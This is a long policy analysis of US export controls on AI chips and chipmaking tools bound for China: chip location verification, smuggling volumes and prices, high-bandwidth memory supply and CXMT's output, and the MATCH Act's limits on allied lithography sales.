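The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. The round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

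A good location check can prove that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it can't find a chip that has stopped responding. Honest operators' chips also go offline sometimes, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling. The check is mainly useful for stopping later shipments. If a buyer planned to smuggle chips through eight equal quarterly orders and missing replies exposed the scheme after the second, the check would prevent three-quarters of the smuggling, even if no chips already delivered were recovered.

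The act would do nothing about chips already in China. Although it has not yet passed, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. The requirement would not cover other buyers, such as a shell company that claims to need servers for its own business. Software is also easier to remove than a mechanism in the chip, though Nvidia would at least know where to look if a customer removed it.

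BIS needs this information because it has so few inspectors. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, enough to fill 35,000 eight-chip servers, or 1,750 for each of the 20 officers BIS planned to have abroad by the end of 2026. The officers could not find that many by visiting data centres at random, but they could visit the few operators whose chips had stopped responding.

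### The price of a smuggled chip

Smugglers charge more than the manufacturer's price, so controls raise the buyer's costs even when the chips get through. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers in the cases it examined usually charged 1.5 to 2 times that price. Individual deals varied, with one broker selling servers worth $50 million for more than $103 million and another selling $180 million worth for $230 million.

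Prices have since risen sharply. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan (about $3.1 million), which is seven to nine times the average value in the trade data if it was an ordinary eight-chip server.

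At the October price, a government determined to run a stolen model would pay about $5.8 billion for 50,000 H100e, up from $1.9 billion a year earlier. China can afford the extra $3.9 billion, though it would be a lot for a start-up.

Enforcement explains only part of the premium. The price of an H200 server tripled in the same year that the US began to license H200 sales, so stricter American controls are unlikely to have been the main cause. Demand for AI grew quickly, and the Chinese government kept most of the licensed chips out of the country. Comparing prices inside and outside China on the same date would show more clearly what enforcement adds, especially for Blackwell chips, which neither government's licences cover.

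### Why more seizures can mean more smuggling

Seizures can rise because officials catch a larger share of smuggled chips or because more chips are being smuggled, so a rise doesn't by itself show that enforcement is working, although officials often cite seizures and prosecutions as evidence that it is. Suppose smugglers try to send 500,000 H100e a year to China and officials seize 10 per cent, so 450,000 arrive. If seizures double from 50,000 to 100,000 the next year, officials may be catching 20 per cent of the same flow, and 400,000 arrive. They may instead still be catching 10 per cent of a flow that has doubled to a million, and 900,000 arrive.

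Prices can help distinguish these cases if the quantity arriving is also measured. Better enforcement should raise the price and reduce the quantity, whereas growing demand raises both. In 2026 prices rose steeply, and the $11 billion in trade statistics is more than the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 would have cost at the Supermicro ratio. This comparison is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests that growing demand contributed more than better enforcement to the year's many cases. Prosecutions also lag behind the smuggling. The Supermicro charges came almost a year after the shipments they describe most precisely.

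### How much enforcement could stop

The baseline for 2027 should be lower than the 550,000 H100e that trade data suggest for 2026, because since November BIS has required licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The effect of that existing rule should not be counted as a benefit of the Chip Security Act. But smugglers will route chips through other countries, and some operators that have lost their Chinese tenants have chips to sell. A reasonable guess is that 200,000 to 500,000 H100e would reach China in 2027 without further measures.

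If location checks, Nvidia's software and more inspectors together stopped 20 to 60 per cent of this smuggling after smugglers adjusted, China would lose 40,000 to 300,000 H100e a year. The loss would be perhaps half as large in the first year, because exported chips might not need a location mechanism until the end of that year. No study has measured how well such checks work against organised smugglers, so the percentages are guesses.

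Enforcement matters more to a state that steals model weights than one would expect from the number of chips smuggled, because most of them are recent Nvidia chips, on which engineers can set up a stolen model fastest. But by Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 could already run about three million agents at 5 per cent utilisation.

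## Restricting high-bandwidth memory

China can make or obtain more AI processors than it has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to pair with them, so its HBM supply largely determines how many accelerators it can finish. The United States has barred direct sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Stopping the HBM that still gets through might deny China another 10,000 to 70,000 H100e a year. Holding back China's own memory industry could deny it perhaps 500,000 H100e in 2028, but any model stolen now would have lost its lead by then.

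### How HBM works

HBM is made from DRAM, the working memory of computers and servers. The manufacturer prints memory circuits on a silicon wafer, etches narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals between the layers of the finished stack. The manufacturer then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cuts it into dies, stacks 8 or 12 of them and bonds each to the next with tiny solder bumps.

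*China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware) describes stacking HBM layers as easier than making the most advanced DRAM dies. But one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer bonded correctly 97 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 69 per cent of 12-layer stacks would.

HBM is fast because its connection to the processor is very wide. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that brings in most HBM revenue today, has 1,024 data lines, according to Notebookcheck. At 9.6 billion bits a second on each line, the stack delivers about 1.2 terabytes a second. Wiring that dense works only over very short distances, so the chip's packager mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on a slab of silicon called an interposer.

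Huawei's newest accelerator comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory, so comparing them shows the effect of going without HBM. The Ascend 950DT has HBM-class memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6, and Epoch AI thinks it is something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones. Eight 950DTs could read the hypothetical stolen model's 200 gigabytes of active weights in 6.25 milliseconds, which allows a single user up to 160 tokens a second. Eight 950PRs would allow up to 64. Each version nevertheless counts as about half an H100e. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing incoming text and saves its HBM for chips that generate output.

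### The December 2024 control

The control covers any memory with a bandwidth density (the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose density so that chip designers could not avoid the rule by using a larger number of smaller stacks. For a stack of about 110 square millimetres, a typical size, the threshold is 220 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of what HBM3E delivers. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

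Most HBM comes from South Korea. SK Hynix had 50 per cent of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). BIS restricts the Korean firms' sales through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. Sales to China, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere else, need a licence. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of refusal, or of approval if the buyer is a foreign-owned company operating in China.

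There are three main ways around the licence requirement:

- HBM already packaged with a processor is exempt if the main function of the package is processing. Only the limits on the finished chip then apply.
- Slower HBM, below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, can go to China without a licence if an American or allied company sells it directly to the chip's designer and ships it straight to the packaging plant. The finished chip generally has to fall below the limits for AI chips, and the parties have to account for the stacks.
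- A temporary general licence lets foreign-headquartered companies assemble and test products containing HBM in China. It expires on 31 December 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

### The Samsung stockpile

BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The study puts Samsung's total direct shipments to China at 11.4 million stacks, and China's total from all suppliers at 13 million. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* blames the US government for the stockpiling because officials signalled the ban nine months ahead.

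The month's delay considerably weakened the control. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 910Cs if a fifth of chips fail in packaging. Those 910Cs would provide about 540,000 H100e, more than smugglers brought into China in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later calculated that some was left:

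1. Huawei received about 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. It used 1.5 million of them in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, which take four stacks each, and 6.1 million in 610,000 910Cs. Both figures allow for 20 per cent of chips failing in packaging.
3. The remaining 2.8 million would make 280,000 more 910Cs.

Smuggled memory used in 910Cs during 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI therefore expected the stockpile to support 430,000 chips in 2026 and then run out. The October report from Reuters fits this timing, describing an intense shortage in which Chinese firms were paying several times more for HBM through unofficial channels.

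### How much CXMT can make

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and the country's main hope for replacing the Korean memory. Grunewald estimates CXMT's 2026 HBM output at about 7 million HBM3 stacks, whereas Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million.

The number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM helps decide between them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If its HBM capacity grew steadily, CXMT started about 100,000 HBM wafers in that time.

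A wafer holds roughly 560 dies of the size HBM needs, enough for 70 eight-layer stacks, so 100,000 wafers would yield 7 million stacks if none were defective. Reuters reported that 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E meets specifications, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At 25 per cent, the wafers would yield 1.75 million usable stacks. CXMT may do better with the older HBM3, but a 50 per cent yield would still give only 3.5 million.

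Grunewald's figure could still be right if CXMT uses many more wafers for HBM than SemiAnalysis estimates. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* cites a Korean trade report that CXMT is converting about 20 per cent of its DRAM output to HBM. That would be around 70,000 wafers a month at its expected year-end capacity, more than double the SemiAnalysis estimate. But CXMT's stock-market filings show that about 99 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary memory, and the shortage would be hard to explain if CXMT were making that much HBM.

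The year's other news also favours the low estimates. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed HBM3 until the second half of 2026. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. By late October CXMT still expected only limited production within two months, and one of Reuters' sources said that in tests its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts possible mass production in 2027. A reasonable range for 2026 is 1.5 to 3.5 million stacks.

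### From stacks to accelerators

The conversion from memory to accelerators is simple:

accelerators = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator.

At eight stacks per chip and a 70 per cent yield, 7 million stacks are enough for about 610,000 910Cs. Grunewald's figure is about 590,000, presumably because the 7 million is rounded up. At 0.77 H100e each, 590,000 chips are worth about 450,000 H100e, the same as the Chinese output for 2026 that the Lawfare analysis implied.

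The packaging yield matters least. Raising it from 70 to 80 per cent, the figure Epoch AI uses, adds only a seventh to the number of chips. (Patel and colleagues make no deduction for packaging when they convert 13 million stacks into 1.6 million 910Cs.)

The choice of chip matters more. Huawei designed the 910C to use the older Samsung memory, while CXMT's new stacks suit the 950DT, whose smaller version needs only four stacks. At a 70 per cent yield, seven million stacks would be enough for about 1.2 million 950DTs, or 620,000 H100e. With the more realistic 1.5 to 3.5 million stacks and an 80 per cent yield, China could make 300,000 to 700,000 950DTs, or 150,000 to 350,000 H100e.

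HBM from CXMT is only one of Huawei's sources of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026:

| Memory | Accelerators | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| LPDDR-type memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 950PRs | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 910Cs | 330,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 950DTs | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs | 40,000 |

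The total is nearly twice the 450,000 H100e of Chinese production in the baseline, so C₀ for the end of 2026 should probably be about 400,000 higher. Not all of this increase will carry over into 2027, because the stockpile will be gone.

The 950DTs are more useful for running a stolen model than the table suggests, because each has slightly more and slightly faster memory than an H100. If Huawei's software were as good as Nvidia's, which it isn't yet, the 240,000 made with Chinese HBM could run about 1.2 million long-task agents. So even the low estimate of Chinese HBM output is enough for a very large deployment after one year of production.

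### What tighter controls could add

Smugglers have used the exemption for packaged memory to supply bare HBM. Patel and colleagues allege that two Samsung distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips with attached HBM that buyers could remove and reuse. BIS could close this route by requiring a licence for any package containing HBM unless the seller shows that the processor works and has a genuine use. It could also ask the South Korean government to check shipments from Korean distributors.

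Patel and colleagues believed that this particular trade had stopped by September 2025. Epoch AI still includes smuggled HBM in its 2026 estimate, which it calls highly speculative. It treats the distributors' unusually high revenue as payment for smuggled memory and assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte. Buyers in unofficial channels now pay several times that price. If the distributors charged that much, the same revenue would represent far less memory.

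By Epoch AI's figures, smuggled HBM was worth about 115,000 H100e to Huawei in 2025 and 40,000 in 2026. If better enforcement stopped 20 to 60 per cent of this smuggling, the same range assumed for smuggled chips, it would deny China roughly 10,000 to 70,000 H100e a year.

Memory also reaches China inside finished chips that are too slow to need a licence. The clearest case was the H20, which had little arithmetic speed but a lot of HBM. BIS could prevent a successor by adding a memory-bandwidth limit to its test for every AI chip. As long as Nvidia sends no such chips to China, the limit would only guard against future sales. If Nvidia would otherwise sell China 500,000 chips like the H20, the limit would deny China only 75,000 H100e measured by arithmetic speed, but up to 500,000 H100s' worth of capacity for long agent tasks. Ending the exception for slower HBM would achieve less, since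 those stacks are already too slow for leading accelerators.

Restricting CXMT's tools and materials could have the largest effect, though not soon. If new controls held its HBM capacity at 30,000 wafers a month from the end of 2026, they would halve the supply for accelerators finished in 2028. Without those controls, on the path that Wang and colleagues expect, CXMT's capacity for the HBM in those accelerators would average about 60,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, so halving the wafers would deny China about 500,000 H100e.

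Such controls could achieve little more than that, because CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy equipment to make the vertical connections from Japan. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that the Chinese firms Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing machines to assemble the stacks.

Chipmaking materials run out faster than tools wear out, so cutting off materials would take effect sooner. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, CXMT still receives large volumes of foreign chemicals and materials that have only one supplier. But a broad ban would reduce CXMT's output of ordinary memory first. HBM will take only about 9 per cent of the company's wafers at the end of 2026, so CXMT could lose half its total output and keep every HBM line running. Controls on materials specific to stacking,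 such as the adhesives that hold a wafer while a machine thins it, would affect HBM more directly.

The same weakness applies to putting CXMT on the Entity List, which BIS had not done when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025. Listing CXMT would extend the licence requirement to everything it buys that falls under US rules, including equipment for its ordinary memory. Tool and material controls would deny most of the same extra compute, so an analyst shouldn't add the two estimates. CXMT could also outsource the stacking to Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu, so BIS would have to cover them too.

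Listing CXMT would be costly for other countries too, because the company has 10 per cent of world DRAM revenue and Wang and colleagues expect demand for memory to exceed supply through 2027.

Beijing's choices could matter more than any of these measures. CXMT has little commercial reason to make more HBM, because ordinary memory currently earns higher margins. But if Beijing acquired a leading model, it could order CXMT to switch production lines to HBM. CXMT would still need the equipment for vertical connections and stacking, so controls on those steps are more useful than controls on DRAM in general.

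### When memory stops being the bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the bottleneck as long as factories have processors waiting for it. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, to produce more Ascend processors than Huawei could finish. If that surplus disappeared and HBM stocks began to grow, processors would have become the bottleneck.

Prices would probably show the change sooner. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose. If the unofficial price of HBM fell towards the Korean price while Chinese accelerators stayed scarce, something other than HBM would be in short supply. A fall in both prices could just mean weaker demand.

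Huawei's products and Beijing's trade requests also suggest that HBM is a constraint. Huawei would have less reason to make the slower 950PR if HBM were plentiful, and it could put 144 gigabytes in the 950DT instead of the 96 that Epoch AI assumes for this year's chips. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines.

Epoch AI expects the constraint to begin shifting from memory to the performance of Huawei's processors by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from about threefold to ninefold.

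## Closing gaps in allied controls on chipmaking tools

Chinese factories already run more than 300 of the lithography machines they use to print advanced chips, so stopping further sales would remove almost no compute before 2029. In 2030 it might remove up to 13% of the AI compute that China would otherwise produce. The MATCH Act, the main proposal for ending the sales, was still before Congress in early December 2026, and the Dutch government was lobbying against it.

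### The machines and who makes them

A factory builds a processor in dozens of layers. For most layers, machines deposit a thin film on the silicon wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted parts. Other machines check the result for defects. Five companies make 80 to 85 per cent of this equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which reports the results of an 11-month congressional investigation in 2025:

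| Company | Headquarters | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines, with about 83 per cent of the market |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, developing, etching, deposition and cleaning |
| Applied Materials | United States | Most steps except lithography |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition and cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

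Lithography is the hardest of these steps for China to supply itself. Even ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped delivering. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese factories then turned to DUV machines (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

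### Printing fine patterns with repeated exposure

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a standard formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can reduce to about 0.28 in practice. An immersion DUV machine uses 193-nanometre light and has water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Its half-pitch is therefore about 40 nanometres, which puts the centres of the lines about 80 nanometres apart. An EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 0.33, so the same formula gives a half-pitch of about 11 nanometres.

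The finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip, the class that SMIC makes for Huawei, are roughly 40 nanometres apart. (The "7" is a trade name, not a measurement.) To print these wires with DUV, engineers can split the pattern between two masks and expose and etch the wafer once with each, so that the second set of lines falls between the first. The two sets have to line up to within a few nanometres, so export rules grade immersion machines partly by overlay, the accuracy of this alignment.

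Engineers can also print a line, deposit a film on both sides of it and then remove the line, which leaves two thinner lines. Doing this twice gives four. The method needs fewer exposures but many more deposition and etching steps, so a factory without EUV also needs more machines from companies such as Tokyo Electron and Lam.

A layer that takes three exposures uses three times as much lithography time as a layer that takes one, and each extra pass can ruin more chips. If a process had 20 extra passes and each ruined 2 per cent of the chips (invented numbers), only 67 per cent would survive, and the factory would have to start 1.5 times as many wafers for the same output. Huawei still gets its Ascend processors from China's 7-nanometre production on older immersion machines, although the House committee judged that this production probably suffers from much lower efficiency and yield.

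### What China has bought

Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of the companies' combined revenue rose from about 25 to 39 per cent. China accounted for 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36 per cent of both ASML's and Applied Materials', according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The House committee's figures for Lam imply about 42 per cent.

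Lithography purchases grew fastest. The committee calculated what share of ASML's machines went to China, by number of units:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three best immersion models. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero the next year, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The older model can also make 7-nanometre chips, so the restriction raised China's costs without preventing it from making them.

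According to IO+, Chinese manufacturers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. ASML's sales in China have since slowed. The country provided 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*, and about 20 per cent in 2026. One likely reason is stockpiling. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

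The committee also found that in 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment, and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list. The three American toolmakers together sold those companies $786 million worth. These sales were not necessarily illegal, and the committee accused nobody of breaking the law.

The $4.2 billion from ASML and Tokyo Electron is only 11 per cent of what China spent that year, but that figure understates the problem because Washington often listed companies after they had bought their tools. For four of the five toolmakers, 45 per cent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025.

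Chipmaking tools could reach China through US licences as well as allied sales. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied to BIS for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22. The committee thought most of that equipment was probably for older kinds of chips.

### Where the controls leave gaps

The most important gap is in the controls on the NXT:1980i. ASML needs a licence to supply this lithography machine to certain advanced factories, such as SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, but other Chinese companies can buy it freely. The same is true of many etching, deposition and inspection tools that work equally well for old and new chips.

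A chipmaker can order equipment for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. US lawmakers want to stop this practice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. A chipmaker can also buy through a sister company. US rules restrict CXMT, for example, but at the time of the House committee's investigation those rules did not restrict CXJD, which has the same ultimate owner and bought from all five toolmakers. Lam's sales to restricted Chinese companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to companies that the US restricted soon afterwards rose by about $2 billion.

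Ownership checks would catch CXJD but could miss looser networks. An agency of the Shenzhen city government owns three chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei, as well as SiCarrier, which is trying to replace ASML. These firms can share equipment and knowledge without owning stakes in one another.

Another gap is the sale of parts to Chinese toolmakers. A company such as SiCarrier needs precise optics, lasers, power generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. If it can buy these from American, Japanese or European suppliers, controls on finished machines help create customers for the machines it builds.

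The US, Dutch and Japanese governments have similar countrywide controls on a few dozen tools that only advanced factories need, but their rules differ, mainly in how they treat particular customers. An American company needs a licence to supply almost anything, including repairs, to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments restrict only the export of specified tools to such factories and let their companies service machines there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has extended some of its controls to tools made abroad, but it exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

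### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would make these exemptions conditional. Allied governments would get a deadline to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If they missed it, BIS would have to impose US controls on their companies' machines.

The legal basis would be very broad. The bill covers any foreign-made product with any controlled US content, and any product containing chips designed or made using American technology. Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains such chips. BIS could also act indirectly by restricting what ASML and others may do with the American parts they buy.

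The House committee's version is considerably milder than the original bill. The table compares the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 2 April, with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), prepared for the committee's vote on 22 April.

| | As introduced | Committee version |
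|---|---|---|
| Tools barred from all of China | All immersion DUV machines, plus tools for cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and the vertical connections in HBM | Immersion DUV machines and tools already on the main US control lists, with others to follow after a review |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial |
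| Factories under the strictest rules | Advanced factories, and any plant linked to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker | Advanced factories, plants of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that US rules already restrict, and Chinese toolmakers |

Both versions would require licences to service machines in the listed factories and would expire after five years. They exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

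The committee version would still close the most important gap, because no Chinese company could buy an immersion machine for any plant. But for tools outside the countrywide ban, the gap for sister sites would largely remain, because the strictest rules would cover only plants that are advanced or already restricted. Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that the sponsors had also dropped the countrywide curbs on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam and Tokyo Electron make.

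Most reports still give the deadline for allies as 150 days. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* uses that figure and describes the House and Senate bills as identical in substance. But the version that the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered for the House defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives 240 days plus 60. If the act became law on 1 January 2027, allies would have until 31 May under the shortest deadline and until 28 October under the longest one in the committee version.

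### Will it pass?

On 5 December, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that Congress was trying to include the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill and hold a final vote before the year-end recess. But three days later, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, warned that the act might slip to 2027. According to IO+, he still expected enough support for continued restrictions on chip technology.

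The reports are compatible, since negotiators can keep a provision in a draft until the last day and then remove it. A delay would be serious because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to introduce the act again.

The White House has kept its distance from the bill. A senior European official told reporters that when the EU complained, the administration said only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

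### The dispute with allies and China

The Dutch government mainly objects to American control over Dutch exports. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) from People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. His government prefers to decide on licences case by case. Dutch members of parliament have backed it, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported in November. The government is coordinating with Brussels, Berlin and Paris, and would ask the US administration not to use the restrictions if the bill became law, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

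The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Europe also has a commercial interest, since JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. Japan has a similar interest. Tokyo Electron depends on China even more than ASML does, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets.

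In April, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against what China calls long-arm jurisdiction. IO+ reports that foreign companies could also face heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML might then have to choose which country's law to break. Beijing could also restrict exports of critical raw materials.

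The sponsors reply that persuasion has failed. Senator Pete Ricketts argues that Beijing easily uses front companies to get around rules that target named companies, and that the current arrangement puts American firms at a disadvantage (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, says China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market.

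Allies have resisted US controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk argues that the chip case is different, because the Netherlands and Japan have negotiated over these controls for years and already accept some US jurisdiction over chip tools. But an administration that did not ask for the law may enforce it loosely, especially if it wants something else from the Dutch or Chinese government.

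### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML says a ban would be counterproductive because China would develop its own tools faster. The House committee answers that Beijing is already trying as hard as it can. China's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, and SiCarrier recently raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary. The committee suspects that Chinese toolmakers could not absorb much more money.

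That is a good answer on funding but a weaker one on customers. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market was only 14 per cent in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020. A factory that can buy from Lam or Tokyo Electron has little reason to use a worse local machine while its maker fixes the faults. If the factory can't buy foreign tools, it has to use the local machine, and the maker learns from the experience.

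A ban is most likely to hold in lithography and most likely to backfire in etching and deposition. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines at or near the standard that advanced production needs, though they may be slower and their makers could not replace the foreign ones quickly. In lithography, China's 2015 industrial plan called for a domestic immersion machine by 2025, but the House committee found that no Chinese company had a commercially viable one by October 2025. A SiCarrier subsidiary had reportedly built a prototype, which SMIC was testing. Getting from a prototype to dozens of reliable machines will probably take years, and longer if suppliers stop selling the optics and lasers.

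### What closing the gaps would remove

A ban on selling new chipmaking machines to China would prevent only the chips those machines would have made. China would keep the machines it has already bought, and the ban would not shut down any existing accelerator or production line. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said of the restricted machines and parts that "without these tools, China can't make their own chips" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)), but that would be true of a country starting from nothing. A model stolen in December 2026 would probably have lost most or all of its lead before BIS blocked the first sale.

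Making AI chips also takes few lithography machines. Suppose China wanted 2 million Ascend 910Cs a year, or about 1.5 million H100e. Each 910C has two processor dies, but the other figures below are rough assumptions.

1. The factories need 4 million working dies. If a wafer holds 80 and 40 per cent of them work, that takes 125,000 wafers.
2. At 40 immersion exposures per wafer, the machines have to make 5 million exposures.
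3. A machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs half the time makes about 1.1 million exposures a year, so five machines are enough.

With half the yield and twice as many exposures, the factories would need about 20 machines. Some of the 300 or more DUV machines in China may be unsuitable, and most are already making memory, phone chips and other products. But a government that had just stolen a leading model could switch 20 of them to making AI chips, if it also had enough of the other tools.

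A ban would have a larger effect on the industry as a whole. At an assumed $75 million each, $13 billion buys about 170 machines, or roughly 75 a year. If purchases continued at that rate, China would have 375 machines at the end of 2027 and 525 at the end of 2029. A ban from the end of 2027 would keep the total at 375, a shortfall of 29 per cent by the end of 2029. If Chinese companies doubled their purchases in 2027 to stockpile machines before the ban, the shortfall would be only 14 per cent. The MATCH Act requires officials who want to give allies more time to explain how they have prevented such stockpiling.

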